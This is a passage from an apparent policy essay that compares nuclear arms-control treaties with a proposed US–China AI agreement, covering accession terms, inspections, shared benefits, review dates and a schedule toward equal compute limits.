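| Open accession | Any state may join | Any state may join, but newcomers must give up the bomb | Any state may join once inspectors have certified its rules for developers |
| Shared benefits | Less fallout for everyone | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Chips, or use of the best models over the internet |
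| Published findings | None, because each government watches for itself | Inspectors report to a board of governments, and some findings become public | Conclusions about compliance, without technical secrets |
| A review date | None | Five-yearly conferences and, until 1995, a deadline for renewal | A date on which the founders' special rights end unless other members renew them |
| A route to equal obligations | Equal duties from the start, but a founders' veto on amendments | A promise to negotiate disarmament, without a deadline | The same limits and inspections for every member by a fixed date |

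Open accession means little if the founders can turn applicants away for unrelated reasons, so the conditions for joining should be technical, and independent judges should decide whether applicants meet them. Belfield expected the international agency that would certify each country's AI regulation to grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes. In 2024 that network included Britain, the United States, Singapore and several other countries, but not China. Outsiders would trust the agency more if neither rival could choose the inspectors on its own.

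His agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear power. Sharing the benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join and something to lose if they cheat. But officials whose job is to spread a technology may be reluctant to report its misuse. Atoms for Peace also helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons. Giving a country access to a model over the internet is safer than shipping it chips, because the owner can withdraw the access, but that also makes the country more dependent on the owner.

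Published findings would let people outside the agreement judge whether it made them safer. Inspectors could report whether each country had kept to the limits and whether it had had any serious accidents. Judging by the race models, though, they should probably not reveal how capable each country's systems were.

A review date helps with what Emery-Xu and colleagues call the Collingridge dilemma. Governments that regulate a new technology early may choose the wrong rules because they don't yet understand the risks, but if they wait, people who refuse to be regulated may already have the technology. A review date lets governments start early and correct mistakes later. It also gives outsiders leverage, as the 25-year limit did in 1995.

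A review could end the restraint itself, since arms limits can lapse without a replacement, as New START's did. Negotiators could avoid this by separating the founders' duties from their privileges. The limits on American and Chinese AI would continue indefinitely, but every ten years the founders would lose their rights to deny chips to others and to veto amendments unless most of the other members voted to renew them.

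Equal obligations will be the hardest term to obtain. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that monitoring like the International Atomic Energy Agency's applies mostly to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse full equality at first, and an outsider who insisted on it might prevent a useful agreement. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no dates or stages for disarmament, so the nuclear powers can always claim to be working on it. A limit on computation could include a schedule for reaching equality. For example, the founders might start with a higher limit than other members and lower it each year until it matched theirs, with inspectors checking every step.
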